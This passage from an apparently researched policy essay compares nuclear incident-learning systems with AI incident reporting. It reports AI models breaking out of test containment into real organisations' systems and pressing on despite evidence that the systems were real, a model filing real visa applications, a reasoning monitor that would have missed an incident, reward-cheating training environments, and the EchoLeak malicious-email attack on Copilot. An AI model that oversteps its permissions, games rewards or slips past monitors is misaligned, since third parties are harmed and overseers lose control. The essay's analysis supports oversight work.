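McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Many companies already gather what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. Following his advice may help a company avoid repeating its own mistakes, but engineers at other companies would not see the incidents or the requirements, and an injured person could find it harder to learn what the company knew.

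### Ways to get more reports

A safe harbour is a legal promise that reporting an event will not itself bring a penalty or supply evidence for a lawsuit. US aviation has both kinds of protection. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Lawyers in damages suits cannot use the conclusions of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence.

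Legal protection for incident reports could let a company shield its worst conduct by reporting it. A narrow law could protect the report but still let plaintiffs obtain the underlying records and question witnesses. It could also deny protection to companies that caused harm deliberately or failed to notify the people affected. But the more exceptions the law contains, the less it will reassure a company's lawyers, so legislators would have to accept either less accountability or fewer reports.

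NASA's part in the pilots' scheme suggests using a trusted third party to receive confidential reports and publish the lessons. Such a body would depend on what companies noticed and chose to send. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in October but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny. Access to companies' records would help more than a channel for reports, since Anthropic came across its January break-in while preparing records for METR.

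Reports are harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. An anonymous pilot is one of many thousands, whereas only a few companies train the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one filed a report. Removing more detail would protect the company better, but readers may need the identifying details, such as the design of a test or the tools available to the model, to understand what caused the incident.

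McGregor wants governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have institutions, such as the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and start with voluntary reporting. Security is politically the easiest place to start, but a government that collected only security incidents would miss many of the failures that matter to the public, including cases like the Philadelphia tip, in which the police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems. McGregor accepts that security methods suit other incidents badly, and wants governments to label the data as security data and broaden the collection later.

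Security reports can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases and some of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because the organisations had asked it to. A developer could immediately give the affected organisation the full account, confidentially share what other developers need, and publish the rest once the flaw is fixed. It is harder to protect information from competitors, because a useful explanation may reveal how a company trains or tests its models, and competitors could still use that information after the fix.

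### Which obstacles are worse in AI

Nuclear operators and AI developers are both embarrassed by failures, reluctant to share proprietary information and inclined to finish an investigation before telling anyone. Competition and liability law make these problems worse in AI. Most countries with nuclear plants hold the operator liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, so victims do not have to prove negligence. People who sue AI companies often have to show what the company knew or should have known, and a good incident report could prove it.

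Misuse of incident reports is also a greater danger in AI than in nuclear power. Someone who reads how a model got past a control may be able to repeat it the same day, whereas a report of a stuck valve does not help anyone jam valves at other plants.

An AI agent can cause trouble on someone else's website without anyone at the developer noticing, whereas a nuclear plant's instruments and staff are in the same place as the reactor. This makes incidents harder for AI developers to detect as they happen. But detecting them afterwards can be easier, because developers can keep complete records of what their models did and search them months later.

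## Why lessons are not acted on, and how to close the loop

Even a clear, prompt report is useless if no reader acts on it. The IAEA's INSAG-23 estimates, from admittedly limited data, that only a few per cent of the reports in the international system had led to concrete action in other countries. If "a few" means three per cent, about six of the roughly 200 reports in the 2005 to 2008 review would have led to action abroad.

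INSAG suggested three reasons why lessons were not acted on. The reports may have been unclear, countries may have had no process for using foreign experience, and the people who needed the reports may not have had access to them. INSAG also knew of cases in which some countries had acted and others had not, with no obvious reason for the difference. It advised every regulator to study how well its country learned from others.

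The estimate is weak evidence. INSAG also noted that few national organisations regularly gave feedback on what they had done about a report, partly because the system had no set way to collect it. If a plant changed a procedure after reading a foreign report, INSAG would probably never have heard. There is also no obvious target to compare the figure with, since a report about a component that only one design uses should lead to no action at most plants. The cases of unexplained inaction are more worrying, because in these at least one country had judged that the lesson needed a response.

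Later publications do not show whether lessons are acted on. For its 2015 update, the OECD NEA collected new descriptions of national programmes from member countries, but INSAG had already found that countries with such programmes kept having repeat events. A later IAEA/NEA summary of IRS reports sorts the lessons into human performance, equipment, and management and oversight, which helps readers find relevant lessons but does not show how many readers used them.

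### The full loop

INSAG wanted those who received a lesson to report back on what they had done with it. The complete process has seven steps, which the 1977 event at Davis-Besse can illustrate:

1. **Event.** The plant records that a relief valve stuck open and that operators interfered with the emergency pumps.
2. **Root cause.** Investigators find that operators judged the amount of coolant by the water level in the pressurizer.
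3. **General lesson.** Someone restates this for plants with different valves: a leak at the top of the pressurizer can raise the level while the reactor is losing water.
4. **Recipient's assessment.** Another plant checks whether its own operators would make the same mistake.
5. **Corrective action.** That plant rewrites its instructions and retrains its operators.
6. **Feedback report.** It tells the original plant and everyone else what it changed.
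7. **Shared summary.** An international body combines the replies, so that a plant that has done nothing can see what others did.

In 1978 engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had completed the first three steps, but the company did not send the lesson to the plants.

Most of INSAG's additions concern what happens after a report goes out. Readers would be able to question the reporting organisation and get an answer. Each country's IRS coordinator would have an explicit duty to report what the country had done in response, such as further analysis, a new regulation, modified equipment or a change in working practice.

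INSAG asked for feedback when a recipient decided to act on a lesson, so silence could mean that the lesson did not apply, that the plant accepted the risk or that nobody had read the report. Asking recipients for a short reason when they do not act would distinguish these cases, although some plants would no doubt write "not applicable" without checking.

INSAG also wanted a central store of lessons, because it had noticed that less experienced specialists sometimes treated a problem as new when their predecessors had already solved it. Even a powerful search tool does not help much with separate event reports, so INSAG proposed organising the store around a common list of safety issues. Someone who looked up relief valves would find past events together with good practice, research results and regulators' conclusions. Operators, regulators, designers, suppliers, researchers and training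 organisations would all have access.

A high-level advisory group would coordinate all this. INSAG wanted the group's members to be responsible for safety decisions in their own countries, and expected them to identify questions that needed joint research.

Some of what INSAG recommended now exists. The two agencies had published three shared summaries before INSAG-23 and published more afterwards; the IAEA calls the 2012 to 2014 summary, based on about 240 reports, the sixth. A draft IAEA safety guide (2026) advises regulators on assessing and improving how they learn from experience, which is close to what INSAG recommended 18 years earlier. It is unclear whether anyone ever produced the routine feedback reports or formed the high-level group. The searchable online IRS was not a response to INSAG, because it was already running when INSAG asked for more.

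### Do root causes transfer?

International exchange is worthwhile only if lessons from one plant apply at others. INSAG argued that they usually do, because root causes fall into a few general categories that do not depend on reactor technology. It listed ageing, incompatible materials, misunderstood physical phenomena and poor communication, besides the managerial failings it wanted reports to discuss.

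A lesson that names a broader category of cause is more likely to be true but less helpful. "Poor communication" fits almost any accident and gives the reader nothing to check. A useful lesson has to be general enough to apply to other equipment but specific enough to suggest a test.

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 contained a lesson of this kind, which was to check whether tests that were supposed to be sealed really were. The lesson also applied to Anthropic, although repairing OpenAI's flaw would not have helped it. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used a misconfigured connection.

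Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how quickly a recipient can act. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. On 27 July it told its testing partner and started contacting the affected organisations. On 30 July, nine days after the original disclosure, it published what was in effect a feedback report, which gave the causes and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

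### Which incidents were repeats

Several developers disclosed similar incidents within a few months. The dates mostly suggest a problem other than the industry's apparent failure to learn.

| Developer | When its models entered outside systems | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 9 September |
| Anthropic | Three incidents, the earliest in April | 30 July |
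| Google | May | September |
| OpenAI | By 16 July | 21 July |
| Meta | By 5 August | 5 August |

Anthropic's January incident and Google's May incident happened before OpenAI's disclosure, so neither company was ignoring that warning. No company knew about the January incident before April, so better feedback between companies could not have spread its lesson by then.

Meta's case suggests that the incidents shared a cause. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the model's unintended internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks to admit* (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular, the security firm that also built the tests in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Unless Meta's test took place after that, its incident was not a missed lesson either.

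It does show why testing firms need to be part of the loop. A developer that searches only its own records may see one odd event, while a supplier with several customers can see a pattern, as Babcock & Wilcox could in 1978. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Those requirements could benefit other developers if the partners apply them to all their work, but Anthropic's arrangement doesn't require this.

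A better candidate for a missed lesson comes from Anthropic itself. In two of the three incidents it reported in July, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and found a real one on the internet. On 31 August Anthropic advised testers to make sure that every task can be solved, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline. The model that filed real visa applications had looked for another route in this way in May and again in August. By the second time Anthropic had the evidence from July, but it had concentrated on cybersecurity tests and other high-risk settings, and filling in a form probably did not seem high-risk. The repeat illustrates how an organisation can fix the kind of case it has just seen and miss the same problem elsewhere, though a few weeks is a short time to change every test a company runs.

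Sometimes a warning reaches the right people and they dismiss it. Anthropic has automated checks for flaws in its training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn. By spring 2026 the checks were flagging problems faster than staff could handle them, and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a warning as a false alarm, leaving a flawed environment in use. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated them only once repaired. This gave the company a reason to follow each warning through to a repair, as the Kemeny Commission had wanted the NRC to do.

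### When the cause stays unknown

The containment failures in Anthropic's cases fit INSAG's categories well. Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, nobody had checked the connection properly, and the company relied largely on a single barrier. Other developers can check for all three problems, whatever model they are testing.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that the real internet was part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after finding that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. A developer that acted only on the July report would have improved its containment but had little reason to examine its models, so recipients need to revisit their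 assessments when the diagnosis changes.

Anthropic's researchers reached the new diagnosis partly by rerunning the incidents. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 generally continued even when they gave it stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that it lacked permission. Nuclear investigators can put other operators in a simulator, but they cannot return the same crew to the same moment with one instrument reading changed.

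Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. In August it had suspected that training environments that reward cheating were partly to blame for the incidents. A model it deliberately trained on 80 such environments did behave much worse in simulations. But biased reasoning did not become more common during the real training runs researchers examined, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The term "biased reasoning" describes behavior that other developers can test for, but it does not identify what they should change in training.

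A remedy may work even if the cause of the problem is not fully understood. Anthropic found that more alignment training, which is meant to teach a model to behave as its developers intend, reduced the bias on a separate test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The models treated the test as a simulation, so these figures may not apply to real systems.

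The comparison also bears on whether lessons expire when developers replace their models every few months. Mythos 5's exact failure rate was soon out of date, but its successors had the same problem to a lesser degree. Lessons about containment and monitoring should last longer. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Any developer that uses one AI model to monitor another can test for that weakness.

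### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes looking for three kinds of cause when an agent goes wrong. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and supporting software. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and calling them cognitive does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

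In the Anthropic cases, the false statement that there was no internet access was a contextual factor, and the model's misreading of evidence that there was access was a cognitive error. Whatever in training made the model prone to that error would be a system factor. The distinction matters for corrective action because a testing firm can correct the instructions, but only the developer can change the training.

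Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart:

- activity logs, covering what went into and came out of each part of the system, with the model's written reasoning;
- documentation of the system, including the exact version and recent changes, and in serious cases access to the model itself so that they can rerun the incident;
- details of the tools, such as what the agent could do with them and what errors they returned.

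Much of the information needed to explain an AI incident is private. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed attackers to extract confidential data with a malicious email. Public advisories described what happened but omitted the information outsiders would need to determine why the assistant complied or whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. Another company reading them would struggle to judge whether its own product had the same weakness. Full logs would not remove all doubt, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

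Companies also delete logs that investigators might need. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It kept them longer if they violated its rules, and it had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Anthropic could find its January incident only because it still had the test records. If something similar had happened in a customer's account, the evidence might have been gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation requires it or when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. Longer storage would make investigations easier but reduce users' privacy.

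### Who has to follow up

Current AI rules mostly deal with getting the first report. Under a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, developers would also report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But GovAI points out that the EU system does not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. The US federal practices of October 2026 include root-cause and after-action steps, but they are voluntary.

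Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to an independent investigation. METR gets access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. Anthropic offered these generous terms voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could decline to offer them.

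GovAI would make such investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. This is the closest current proposal to INSAG's full loop. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a permanent independent agency to find root causes and recommend safety improvements. A permanent body could build up expertise and compare cases across companies better than a series of separately negotiated investigations could.

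Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These auditors could check whether a company had carried out the fixes it promised. However, auditing controls is different from investigating an incident, and the companies are hiring the auditors themselves.

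Feedback reports would be easy to add to any of these arrangements. After a serious incident, a regulator could send a summary to each leading developer and the main testing firms, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Each recipient would have to report whether the problem could arise in its systems, what it had checked and changed, or why it had changed nothing. The IRS has to gather such answers from dozens of countries, but an AI regulator could start with perhaps a dozen companies. Some would send empty assurances, so auditors should compare a sample of the answers with the companies' records.
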